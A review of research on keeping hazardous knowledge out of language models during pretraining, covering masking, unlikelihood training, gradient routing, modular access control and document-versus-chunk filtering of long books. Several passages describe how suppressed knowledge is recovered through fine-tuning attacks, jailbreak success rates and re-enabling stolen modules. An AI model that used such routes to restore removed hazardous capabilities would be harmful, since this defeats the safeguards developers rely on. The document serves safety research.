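Sometimes a developer wants the model to understand the flagged text. A model that moderates online comments, for example, has to recognize insults without writing them. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested two ways to train such a model. One was loss masking. The other, called unlikelihood training, penalizes the model for expecting a risky token. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the token that comes next, the losses are:

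- Ordinary token: −log *p*
- Masked token: 0
- Penalized token: −log(1 − *p*)

The penalty is about 2.3 when the model gives a risky token a 90% probability, but only 0.01 when the probability is 1%. Training therefore discourages risky text most strongly when the model already predicts it well.

Wang and colleagues continued training OLMo 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 4 billion tokens. About 5% of these came from toxic Reddit discussions, which the model's original developers had largely filtered out. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity. The team masked both clearly toxic and possibly toxic sentences, but penalized only the clearly toxic ones, because penalizing the possibly toxic ones slightly damaged the model.

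Both methods made toxic comments easier to identify from the model's internal activity than ordinary training on the same text did. The resulting models also produced significantly less toxic text than the ordinarily trained model. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the toxic ones had to be included in the input. Unlikelihood training also made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text.

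The same ability is a drawback when the flagged text is a weapons method. A model that has understood the method might explain it in its own words, even if it can't reproduce the original passage. Wang and colleagues also trained models on documents about fictitious people and things, and the models could answer questions about these subjects without naming them. That could help with copyrighted material, where the exact wording matters, but the meaning matters more for hazardous knowledge. This is a reason to hide hazardous text instead of masking it.

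### Training against the removed text

Glarou and Jaggi also used some of the documents they had filtered out to push the model away from medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting documents from the most medical quarter of the removed text.

Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, about 20 times as many as with the document filter alone and 9 times as many as with token filtering. At that size, this approach also hurt biology performance less than token filtering did, raising loss on biology exam questions by 0.59 instead of 1.01. In the smallest model, it hurt biology performance more than token filtering did.

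The advantage was smaller on medical exam questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning to about 16 million tokens, the suppressed model's loss on those questions converged with the token-filtered model's. An attacker with enough text would therefore face little extra difficulty. Glarou and Jaggi did not test combining suppression with token filtering, which might be harder to undo than either alone.

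### Routing a hazard into removable parameters

Under every treatment described so far, the model learns as usual from any passage the filter misses. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that can contain some of what the model learns from such passages.

For each prediction, training software calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Ordinary training uses the gradient to update the whole network. Gradient routing blocks or weakens some of the updates, so that flagged text mainly changes a chosen part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

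The team first tested this on a model with 28 million parameters and a collection of children's stories, in which they treated any story that mentioned forests or trees as unwanted. They used three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. Train the model on all the stories, directing what it learns from selected words in the forest stories toward the extra neurons.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then briefly train the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

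When every forest story was labeled, ordinary filtering was the hardest method to undo. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more knowledge than filtering, even after the team retrained the models on 64 forest stories. But gradient routing made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew as the team routed more text.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. The extra neurons learn about forests from the labeled stories. When an unlabeled forest story appears, those neurons already help to predict it, so the rest of the network has less to learn. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one part of a model, and related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same part.

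Their test on virology separated the subjects less clearly. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA", in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss on general web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on biology papers related to weapons. After a little more training on web text and then on two of the biology papers, the increases were 0.03 on web text and 0.18 on the biology papers. The method separated the subjects only after this extra training, and the remaining effect on biology was small.

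### Handling uncertain labels

*Beyond Data Filtering*, by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, tests an improved version of gradient routing. Before training, the team reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. In their Wikipedia model, they reserved one of the layer's 32 attention heads, which connect information from different tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units in its other main component. During training, they treat each piece of text according to its label.

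| Label | How the model reads the text | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently unwanted | With the whole network | Reserved ones only |
| Confidently harmless | With the reserved part switched off | All except the reserved ones |
| Uncertain or unlabeled | With the whole network | All |

During training, the team switches off the reserved parameters for harmless text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the team sets these parameters to zero. The method needs some reliable examples of both unwanted and harmless text, but it doesn't require the team to classify every document as one or the other. In the Wikipedia experiment, the team left 90% of the non-biology text in the uncertain group.

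To measure the effect of missed text, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one test they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. The model predicted Spanish only about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is a leakage of less than 1%, whereas with ordinary filtering the model learns from all the missed text. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

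The improvement came with weaker English performance. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabeled, the model predicted English about as well as a filtered model that had completed only 80% of its training. Shilov and colleagues' method still gave a better trade-off than filtering, because at any given level of English performance it left the model worse at Spanish.

The Wikipedia test used labels with natural errors. An automatic classifier gave each article one main subject, so an article labeled as medicine or chemistry could still contain biology. The team compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on neighboring subjects. Their method suppressed biology more than either filter did. It preserved knowledge of the neighboring subjects better than the strict filter, though not as well as the weak one. The resulting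 model's general performance matched that of an unfiltered model trained with about 5% less computation.

The knowledge was about as hard to restore with fine-tuning as it was after strict filtering. Part of this resistance may be because the model was weaker overall. A weakly filtered model, stopped early in training at the same level of general performance, improved in much the same way by the later stages of fine-tuning.

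### Separate modules for separate hazards

A developer may want to offer a model's virology knowledge to vetted researchers and keep it from everyone else, but training a separately filtered model for each group would be expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), an ICML paper from AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere, proposes a cheaper approach called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

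GRAM adds several small modules to each layer of a model, one for each restricted subject. The team's main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. Each module was a tenth the width of the main component beside it. Training followed these rules:

- On text about a restricted subject, the model uses its main network and that subject's module. Training always updates the module, but updates the main network only half the time.
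- On general text, training updates the main network. A fifth of the time, it also switches on and updates a random module, so that the model gets used to working with or without modules.
- On unlabeled text, the model uses and updates everything.

After training, the developer can switch off or delete any module. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. The model maintained its performance on virology when the team switched on all four modules, even though it had never trained with all four on.

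Roland and colleagues measured removal by a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to predict a subject equally well. A lower ratio means better removal. When all the text was correctly labeled, GRAM removed the restricted subjects about as well as filtering did. When half the text had no labels, the ratio on restricted subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. The team suspects that absorption explains the difference.

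A ratio of 0.60 is still weak suppression, equivalent to a compute slowdown of only about 1.7-fold, compared with about 1.2-fold for a ratio of 0.85. Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown came from a larger model, a different subject and a filter that labeled every token, so the figures can't be used to rank the two methods. But they show that isolation only partly makes up for missing labels.

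Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and both methods removed restricted subjects more effectively as the models grew. The team trained only one model of each kind at each of the two largest sizes. Their fine-tuning attacks used about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They measured text prediction rather than the ability to carry out tasks, and did not test whether later chat training would weaken the separation.

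These experiments provide little direct evidence about isolating a flagged passage within a harmless document. GRAM's labels applied to whole datasets, including a collection of life sciences papers for virology, and Shilov and colleagues labeled whole Wikipedia articles. Cloud and colleagues routed individual tokens, but their virology test used a fixed list of words and ignored context. A token classifier could supply better labels, but a developer would then have to update different parameters for different parts of the same document.

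Anthropic calls the GRAM results preliminary. It has not used the method in a production model and isn't sure it ever will. Isolation also creates a security problem that redaction avoids, because the developer first trains a model that has the hazardous knowledge. Someone who steals the complete model gets the restricted modules too. A developer releasing the model's parameters to the public would have to delete those modules first, since users could otherwise switch them back on. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that even then, clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap, as they do in making vaccines and biological weapons.

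## How much benign text each unit discards, and what that costs

Redacting, masking or isolating passages takes more work than deleting whole documents. That work is worthwhile only if deleting whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and the loss makes the model worse.

### How widely medical text spreads

Rathi and Radford used their token classifier to count the medical tokens in each document of FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages they trained their models on.

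| Medical share of the document | Share of documents |
|---|---:|
| None | about 23% |
| Some, up to a tenth | about 40% |
| More than a tenth | about 37% |

Their document classifier flags 18% of the documents, and only half the tokens in those documents are medical. If all documents were equally long, three possible document rules would have these effects:

- Deleting the flagged 18% removes medical text equal to 9% of the corpus, along with the same amount of harmless text. At least another 19% of documents are more than a tenth medical and stay in the corpus.
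- Deleting every document that is more than a tenth medical removes 37% of the corpus.
- Deleting every document with any medical text removes 77%. The 40% of documents that this rule adds contain at least nine harmless tokens for each medical one.

No threshold cleanly separates medical documents from the rest, because so many documents contain a little medical text. A lenient threshold leaves a lot of medical text in the corpus, and a strict one deletes most of the corpus. A token filter avoids this choice because it can remove only the medical text, even if that is just 3% of a page.

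The 77% figure is probably too high. A classifier that wrongly marks one harmless token in a hundred would mark ten tokens as medical in a 1,000-token page about gardening. Many of the correctly marked tokens are probably passing mentions that teach a model little medicine. Text about weapons is much rarer than text about medicine, so it could be spread across documents quite differently.

### Text lost and ability lost

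Deleting harmless text hurts a model only if the model can't learn the same things from the text that remains. Glarou and Jaggi deleted a fifth of their corpus with a document filter, and their largest model's loss on the kinds of pages that survived fell by 0.02. Loss on general exam questions rose by only 0.03, compared with 0.44 on biology questions. The filtered model trained for as many steps as the unfiltered one, so other pages took the place of the deleted ones.

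Glarou and Jaggi's token filter, which suppressed medicine more strongly, raised the same model's loss by 0.06 on general pages and 0.12 on general questions. It also hurt performance on biology more. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering reduced biology performance only slightly, and did less damage than document filtering when both suppressed medicine equally. Token filtering is therefore not necessarily the more wasteful method.

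O'Brien and colleagues found that their document filters barely changed general test scores, but they trained every model on the same 550 billion tokens, which meant the filtered models reread a little of the remaining text. For the weak filter, they also refilled the annealing data with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. The weakly filtered model scored 0.1 points below the unfiltered model on MMLU, so the result suggests that other scientific text can make up for the text that was deleted. A developer with no other scientific text to add might see a larger drop.

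The kind of text a filter removes can matter more than the amount. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of a corpus, then fine-tuned and tested them on question answering. The table shows some of their results for the web corpus C4, without the blocklist that removes a page if it contains a single listed word.

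| Documents removed | Share of C4 removed | Change in average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lowest-quality text | 9% | +2.5% |
| Low-quality text, stricter threshold | 27% | +1.2% |
| Most toxic text | 5% | −0.7% |
| Toxic text, stricter threshold | 24% | −2.0% |

Removing about a quarter of the corpus raised the average score in one case and lowered it in the other, so the amount of text lost can't explain both results. The stricter toxicity filter also lowered scores on biomedical questions by 3.3%, although those questions are unrelated to insults or threats.

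### What average scores hide

If a filter lowered a model's virology score by 20 points and left MMLU's other 56 subjects unchanged, a simple average across subjects would fall by only 0.35 points. Researchers often describe larger differences as no meaningful change.

O'Brien and colleagues partly avoided this problem by splitting the test into two subsets, one covering 53 subjects outside biology and the other covering high-school and college biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of both because those subjects overlap with the knowledge they wanted to remove. This works for testing whether a filter spares unrelated subjects, but neither subset measures how much ordinary virology a medical student would lose. Similarly, Rathi and Radford count virology and immunology as medicine, so they treat a model's ignorance of these subjects as a success.

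Researchers therefore often leave out the knowledge most at risk when they measure the harm from filtering. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in unpredictable ways that standard benchmarks don't capture. They expect better classifiers to reduce the problem, though these would still discard the harmless parts of partly hazardous documents.

Longpre and colleagues provide some evidence that average scores can hide losses in specialist subjects. They trained models on the Pile, a collection with 22 sources, leaving out one group of sources at a time. Without PubMed, which supplies 15% of the data, scores on biomedical questions fell by 5.8%, but the average across all 27 question sets fell by only 1.2%. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments with publisher opt-outs, with small losses in biomedicine and none in the general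 average.

Models also learn specialist knowledge from general text. When Longpre and colleagues left out the Pile's Common Crawl pages instead, biomedical scores fell by 4.6%, almost as much as without PubMed. Those pages make up 27% of the data and cover many subjects, including some of the same medicine. General web text can therefore replace some of what a model loses when a filter removes research papers, though it is less likely to contain details that only a few papers report.

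### Filtering far more than the target

A developer who worries more about missing hazardous text than about losing benign text could lower the threshold until the filter removes a large share of all text. Suppose it removes 99% of the medical tokens and 60% of the harmless ones. A large enough model might learn the harmless subjects well from the remaining 40% but learn little medicine from the remaining 1%.

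Rathi and Radford tested this idea by training models with up to 521 million parameters and masking different shares of the text. As the models grew, heavier filtering brought them closer to the best trade-off, which is to predict medical text very poorly and everything else well. But it also made the models worse at everything, so a developer would have to train a larger model to recover the lost performance.

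The argument holds only if the developer can keep adding compute and enough harmless text remains for a larger model to learn from. Results from masking may also understate how much aggressive filtering would harm a model if the text were deleted, because a model trained with masking still reads the masked tokens as context for the ones it has to predict.

### When good text is scarce

In most filtering experiments, the developer can replace deleted text with more text, but this may become harder. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3%.

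A developer who runs short can train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in which up to four passes over the data worked almost as well as fresh text. After that, extra passes helped much less. To keep the total amount of training constant, a developer who filters the corpus needs more passes:

- Passes after filtering = planned passes ÷ (1 − share of text removed)

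If the developer planned one pass over the data, removing 20% of the text means training on the same amount of text takes 1.25 passes, which should barely affect the model's performance. If the developer planned four passes, it now takes five, which is beyond the range where repetition did almost no harm. The effect of the same filter can therefore depend on how many passes the developer had already planned.

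Kim and colleagues found that too much repetition can make a model worse. They trained models on only 200 million tokens, and after enough passes the models began to memorize the text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. It helped to use up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters toward zero, and to average the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard method would need about five times as much text to match the result.

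A fivefold gain from better training methods is much larger than the loss from a filter that removes 5% or even 20% of a corpus, so it could make up for the lost volume. But the model still couldn't learn a fact that appeared only in the deleted text.

Text that looks worthless may also become useful when compute is plentiful. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five common quality filters to about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The filters kept between 2% and 50% of the text. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text. A 15-million-parameter model did worse without a filter than with four of the five, and the gap showed no sign of closing. For a 330-million-parameter model, even adding pages with their words in random order eventually helped.

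Mohri and colleagues predict that training on unfiltered text could beat training on text selected by one standard filter, given a pool of 240 trillion tokens and about 10³⁰ computing operations. That is roughly 700 times the compute needed to train a trillion-parameter model on the pool once, so the prediction extends far beyond their experiments. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) tested different thresholds for quality filters and found no clear trend in how the best threshold changes with compute.

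These filters all remove at least half of the text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed less than a tenth of the documents. The studies also measure general performance, so they provide little evidence about specialist knowledge. They do weaken the argument that, because most of the discarded text was poor, a developer can ignore the loss of benign text. Finer filtering therefore becomes more valuable as good text becomes scarcer.

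Specialist text may become scarce long before web text does. Academic PDFs supply only about a tenth of the tokens in Olmo 3's pool. Longpre and colleagues found that papers from PubMed and other academic sources score low on a common quality classifier, so a quality filter may already have removed useful specialist pages from the web data. A biosecurity filter would then remove more text from the same subjects.

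Rewriting harmful text can also preserve some of the useful information that filtering would discard. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rephrasing harmful pages and adding explanations of the potential harm, to avoid losing historical and scientific information. This suits a hateful speech with historical value better than weapons instructions, because the information in the instructions is itself hazardous.

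### Refusing questions about a missing subject

Besides discarding harmless text, filtering might make a model harder to control, because a model that has never read about a subject may not recognize when to refuse. In Rathi and Radford's refusal test, the model trained with placeholders learned to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary requests, but the document-filtered model refused both kinds of request at similar rates.

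Rathi and Radford suspect that a model refuses by telling unfamiliar text from familiar text. If so, their document filter may have made that distinction less clear, because it left many documents with some medical text in the corpus. Medical words would then be only partly familiar to the model.

The document filter did somewhat better in a second version of the test, where the models learned to refuse by producing a single special token instead of writing a refusal. The document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on health questions. Its poor result in the first test may therefore be partly due to how the researchers taught it to refuse.

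In models with 61 million parameters, token filtering impaired the ability to distinguish neurology from infectious disease much more than document filtering did. A developer who wants a model to discuss vaccine side effects but refuse questions about growing viruses probably needs it to make this kind of distinction.

### Why toxic text may be different

By contrast, research on toxic text suggests that removing it can make a model harder to control. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, models trained on heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognizing toxicity. The models best at recognizing it were trained on data filtered in reverse, with the *least* toxic documents removed.

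In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic training data could make toxicity easier to remove later. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 and different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. Because the amount of C4 was fixed, the toxic text did not displace clean text.

The next table compares the toxicity of replies, on a scale from 0 to 100, from a model trained without 4chan text and one whose training data was 10% 4chan. Steering changes a model's internal activity while it generates text. Preference training teaches a model to favor better replies over worse ones.

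| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The toxic data made the untreated model worse but every treatment more effective, although the improvement from fine-tuning was small. With strong steering, an automated jailbreak method succeeded on 38.5% of prompts against the model trained on 4chan text and 46% against the model trained without it. The benefit for steering peaked at 10% toxic data, and Li and colleagues say developers would need to find the right amount for their own models.

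Li and colleagues explain the results by how models represent concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has separate dimensions for, so some of them overlap. If toxic text is rare, the model's representation of toxicity may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing toxicity then damages those concepts too. More toxic examples can help the model separate toxicity from other concepts. In a toy experiment with artificial sequences, the representation of a rare kind of sequence became more distinct as Li and colleagues added examples of it.

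O'Brien and colleagues reconcile these findings with their own by distinguishing precise knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to insult people. A developer can remove precise knowledge by removing the few documents that contain it, but a model can be abusive without knowing any particular fact, and it may need to understand abuse to avoid it. They present this as a hypothesis, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar pattern, in which filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

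Rathi and Radford offer a related explanation. Even after filtering, a model will have seen most of the words in an insult used harmlessly elsewhere, so it can't recognize the insult by its unfamiliar words. But a token filter can remove nearly all specialist medical words, leaving them unfamiliar to the model.

Some weapons hazards may resemble insults in this respect. If a dangerous procedure consists of ordinary laboratory steps, most of those steps will also appear in the harmless documents the model was trained on. The model would probably not treat a question about the procedure as unfamiliar, so the refusal results for medicine might not carry over. Computer security is similarly difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists filtering such closely connected abilities as an open problem,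 and also raises the question of whether filtering one subject can cause substantial unintended changes in another.

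## Textbooks, theses and other long documents

Document filters discard the most harmless text per decision when they delete a book. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, counted the tokens in about a million volumes from Harvard Library. The average volume has between 231,000 and 290,000 tokens, depending on the tokenizer, and over 629,000 volumes have more than 100,000. Most of the volumes with a known date are from 1820–1920, so they contain little modern virology, but a virology textbook can be just as long.

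The classifiers that developers run over a whole corpus can process only part of a long document at once. ModernBERT, the model behind O'Brien and colleagues' filter, takes up to 8,192 tokens. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) report in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* that many filtering systems still use older models limited to 512. A long document is therefore scored in parts, and the developer needs an aggregation rule to turn the scores into one decision.

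### How corpora store books and theses

Whether a textbook counts as one document depends partly on how it was collected. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe a large collection of openly licensed text in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They converted the books in one open-access directory from whole PDFs, but extracted the textbooks on another site, LibreTexts, section by section. They also counted a full day of messages in a chat channel as one document. A document filter could treat the same chapter very differently depending on whether the book was converted whole or extracted by section.

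Many long documents come from PDFs. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 3 trillion tokens from PDFs in Common Crawl. Until April 2025, Common Crawl cut off any file larger than 1 MB, which was one reason 25.6% of the PDFs in one 2023 snapshot were incomplete. The Hugging Face team tried to download 303 million such files again and retrieved 162 million. A developer who doesn't download incomplete files again may be filtering a thesis based on only part of its text.

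### When any chunk can remove the book

A textbook of 240,000 tokens makes 30 chunks, and under O'Brien and colleagues' rule, a single high score removes the whole book. Suppose each harmless chunk has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the alarms are independent:

- Chance of removing a harmless document = 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where *n* is the number of chunks
- One chunk: 1%
- 30 chunks: 26%
- 100 chunks: 63%

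To bring the textbook's risk back down to 1%, the developer would need a classifier that wrongly flags only about one chunk in 3,000.

Errors within a real book are unlikely to be independent. A classifier that mistakes immunology for weapons research will probably do so throughout an immunology textbook and almost never in a history book. *LaFiCMIL* (2023), a paper on classifying large files, notes that chunks of a file are correlated because its paragraphs depend on each other. Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026) found in *MIL-BERT* that their classifier gave similar scores to excerpts from the same news outlet, probably because the outlet's topics and views were consistent and some excerpts overlapped.

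This correlation concentrates false alarms in fewer books. Suppose a tenth of the books cover biology, and the false-alarm rate per chunk is 9.1% in those books and 0.1% in the rest. The average is still 1%, but the filter wrongly removes 94% of the biology books and about 3% of the others, or 12% overall. The 26% estimate is too high for the library as a whole and much too low for biology.

No study appears to have measured how often hazard filters wrongly remove long scientific texts, or what a model loses when they do. O'Brien and colleagues did not break down their filter's errors by document length, and their corpus was a poor test of the problem. By their counts, web documents in the main training stage averaged about 1,220 tokens, while academic documents in the annealing stage averaged only about 370, roughly the length of an abstract. Their finding that filtering barely affected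 general ability may therefore not hold for a corpus full of textbooks.

### Averages, counts and shares

Averaging the scores creates the opposite problem. If one chunk of the textbook scores 0.95 and the other 29 score 0.01, the mean is:

- (0.95 + 29 × 0.01) ÷ 30 = 0.04

A rule that removes books with a mean score above 0.5 would keep this one, including a hazardous passage almost as long as the average academic PDF. Applying O'Brien and colleagues' lower threshold of 0.0105 to the mean would remove the book, but it would also remove a harmless book whose chunks all scored 0.011.

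*Learning from Majority Label* (2025) lists several other ways to combine scores, including formulas that favor high scores without using only the highest. Cadigan and colleagues averaged the three highest scores for each class in one experiment. The next table applies five rules to three invented documents whose chunks each score either 0.95 or 0.01.

| Remove the document if | Textbook: 1 of 30 chunks high | Review paper: 2 of 5 high | Handbook: 3 of 100 high |
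|---|---|---|---|
| The highest score is above 0.5 | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| The mean is above 0.5 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| The mean of the three highest is above 0.5 | Keep | Remove | Remove |
| At least three chunks are above 0.5 | Keep | Keep | Remove |
| At least 10% of chunks are above 0.5 | Keep | Remove | Keep |

Rules based on the highest chunk score or the number of flagged chunks are more likely to remove longer documents, because each extra chunk is another chance to trigger them. Requiring three flagged chunks reduces this problem considerably. If each harmless chunk had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, this rule would wrongly remove 0.3% of harmless 30-chunk books and 8% of harmless 100-chunk books. However, it would also keep books with only one or two hazardous chunks.

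Rules based on a mean or a share allow more hazardous text in longer documents. The 10% rule would almost never remove a harmless 100-chunk handbook by accident, but it would also keep a handbook of that length with nine hazardous chunks, or about 74,000 tokens. A dangerous method is just as dangerous in a longer book, so these rules are better for judging a book's main subject than for judging whether it contains a hazard.

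The maximum is the best of the five for finding a book with one dangerous passage. Its main drawback comes from deleting the rest of the book too.

### Why counting words penalizes length

Like C4's one-word rule, O'Brien and colleagues' two-term blocklist is more likely to flag longer documents, because the terms can be any distance apart. Suppose harmless text contains one listed term per 10,000 tokens on average, scattered at random. The chance of finding at least two would be:

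- Web page of 1,220 tokens: 0.7%
- Academic PDF of 9,600 tokens: 25%
- Textbook of 240,000 tokens: almost 100%

In practice, blocklisted terms cluster by subject, so a novel might pass the filter while a biology textbook would trigger the rule many times over. The textbook's index alone could trigger it, because it lists every virus the book mentions. A classifier applied after the blocklist checks a long book again, but a single chunk can still cause the whole book to be removed.

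Dividing the number of terms by the document's length would remove the bias against long documents, but the filter could then miss a dangerous appendix in a long book. Counting terms within each chunk avoids both problems, as long as the developer removes only the chunks that exceed the limit.

### Removing only the flagged chunks

Judging whole documents is still the convention. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) describes data selection as deciding whether to keep each document. But deleting whole books is not technically necessary. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on windows of 2,048 tokens, so two distant chapters would never have appeared in the same window anyway.

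With the same independent 1% false-alarm rate, removing only the flagged chunks would discard an average of 2,400 tokens per harmless textbook, compared with about 62,000 for deleting whole books. If one chunk is truly hazardous, removing only that chunk keeps the other 97% of the book. Rathi and Radford's results support finer removal in general, though they did not test it on books.

Finding one hazardous chunk in a book makes it more likely that the classifier has missed another, because chunks from the same book resemble each other. A developer could therefore lower the threshold for flagging neighboring chunks, much as Rathi and Radford extended their labels to neighboring tokens.

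Another option is to limit how much of a document can be cut. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pipeline for improving the quality of web text, removes bad lines but rejects the whole document if this deletes more than 5% of its tokens. Under that limit, the textbook would survive losing one chunk (3.4% of its text) but not two. Rejection makes sense for badly extracted pages, where many bad lines suggest that the rest is also poor. For a hazard filter, it might work better to send documents that exceed the limit for closer review.

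Fixed-length chunks might also split a hazardous passage into two halves that each look harmless. *DataOrchestra* (2026), another project on cleaning training text, includes a note to its language model that chunks may begin or end mid-sentence. Overlapping chunks help. Cadigan and colleagues used 256-token excerpts and started a new one every 64 tokens, so most passages appeared in four of them, but this meant processing about four times as much text.

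Cutting chunks from a book may also make it less useful for teaching a model to handle long inputs. Kandpal and colleagues value books because they help models learn connections across long stretches of text. In *Data Darwinism Part I*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued training models on scientific books and papers, and windows of 32,000 tokens eventually gave scores 0.8 points higher than windows of 4,000. But even the longer window holds less than a seventh of the textbook, so a missing chunk affects only the windows around it, while deleting the book removes them all.

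### Splitting books before filtering

A developer could instead divide each book into chapters and filter these as separate documents. A chapter is a natural unit to classify, and wrongly flagging one would not remove the others. A long chapter might still have to be split into several chunks, but far fewer than the whole book would need.

Chapters can be hard to find in scanned text. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, point out that many volumes run for long stretches without any marked divisions. They split the Harvard books by topic instead:

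1. Divide the text into sentences and represent the meaning of each as a list of numbers.
2. At each gap between sentences, compare the average meaning of the five sentences before it with that of the five after it.
3. Place a boundary where the similarity drops sharply, keeping at least three sentences in each paragraph.
4. Repeat the process on the resulting paragraphs to group them into sections.

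One method split 983,003 book volumes into 297 million sections, about 300 per volume, with an average of 730 tokens each. Repeating the process would give larger units, closer to chapters. The method took about six seconds per volume on ordinary processors, so it needs little enough computation to use on a large corpus.

Topic boundaries would suit a hazard that occupies its own section, but not one that runs through several. Tables are a particular weakness because the scanning software sometimes put every cell on its own line, and the team's rule for deleting page numbers then removed many of the cells. In one old book of multiplication tables, the rule deleted an average of 8.7 "page numbers" per page. A hazard filter might therefore not receive the quantities that make a procedure dangerous.

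Lowry-Duda and colleagues mostly labeled text instead of deleting it, and separated each book's main text from its front and back matter, such as indexes and bibliographies. A developer could use these labels to keep an index from triggering the blocklist, and could later reverse a filtering decision without rebuilding the corpus. The team warns that carelessly removing duplicate chunks breaks up books, and removing hazardous chunks would leave similar gaps.

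### Learning which passages matter

Chunk filters need a classifier that works on individual passages, but most expert labels apply to whole papers. Multiple-instance learning trains a classifier to identify the relevant passages using only document labels. It treats each document as a "bag" of passages and, in its standard form, assumes that a bag is positive if at least one of its passages is. *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis* (2017) used this method to learn the sentiment of each segment of a product or film review from the review's overall rating.

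Cadigan and colleagues extended the approach to collections of nearly a million tokens. Their model first scans every excerpt to select the few that most affect the decision. It then learns from a second pass over only those, which keeps memory use low. The method relies on what they call signal locality, meaning that one or a few passages are enough to support the classification.

These results suggest that a classifier that works well on whole documents may be much worse at judging their parts. The model set a new record for identifying the political bias of news outlets, with an average F1 of 0.87 across the classes, but scored 0.39 on individual articles. On stories with distressing content, it identified the right passages with 71% accuracy, compared with 75% for a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on the task.

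A hazard filter could use this method to turn experts' labels for whole papers into scores for individual passages. It would work best when the hazardous content is in one section, though the classifier could still score passages by their topic rather than their hazard.

### Sending long texts to a slower reviewer

A developer could also have a larger model or a human expert review each flagged book. By the usual rule of thumb, running a 70-billion-parameter model on a book takes more than three times as much computation as training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on it. If the model being trained has a trillion parameters, the review would add only about 2% to the computation for that book. Human experts cost far more, so they could check only a small number of books.

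A model that reads a whole book at once may not reliably detect hazardous passages. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed toxic or hateful sentences with harmless ones in inputs of 600–6,000 tokens and asked three models to identify the harmful ones. The models missed more as the inputs got longer, and generally did best when the harmful sentences came at the beginning. They also struggled when harmful text was rare, as it would be in a textbook with one dangerous section.

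The three models had only 7–8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so today's best models may do much better. The inputs were also random collections of sentences, without the chapter headings and connected argument that might help a reviewer. Still, the results support showing the reviewer each flagged chunk with the pages around it instead of asking for a single verdict on the whole book.

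The code in *FinePDFs-DCLM classifier (English)*, the documentation for a text-quality classifier, scores only the first and last chunks of a long document and takes the higher score. That may be enough to judge writing quality, but a hazard filter that did this would miss any hazardous passage in the middle of a thesis.

### Definitions and tables chapters away

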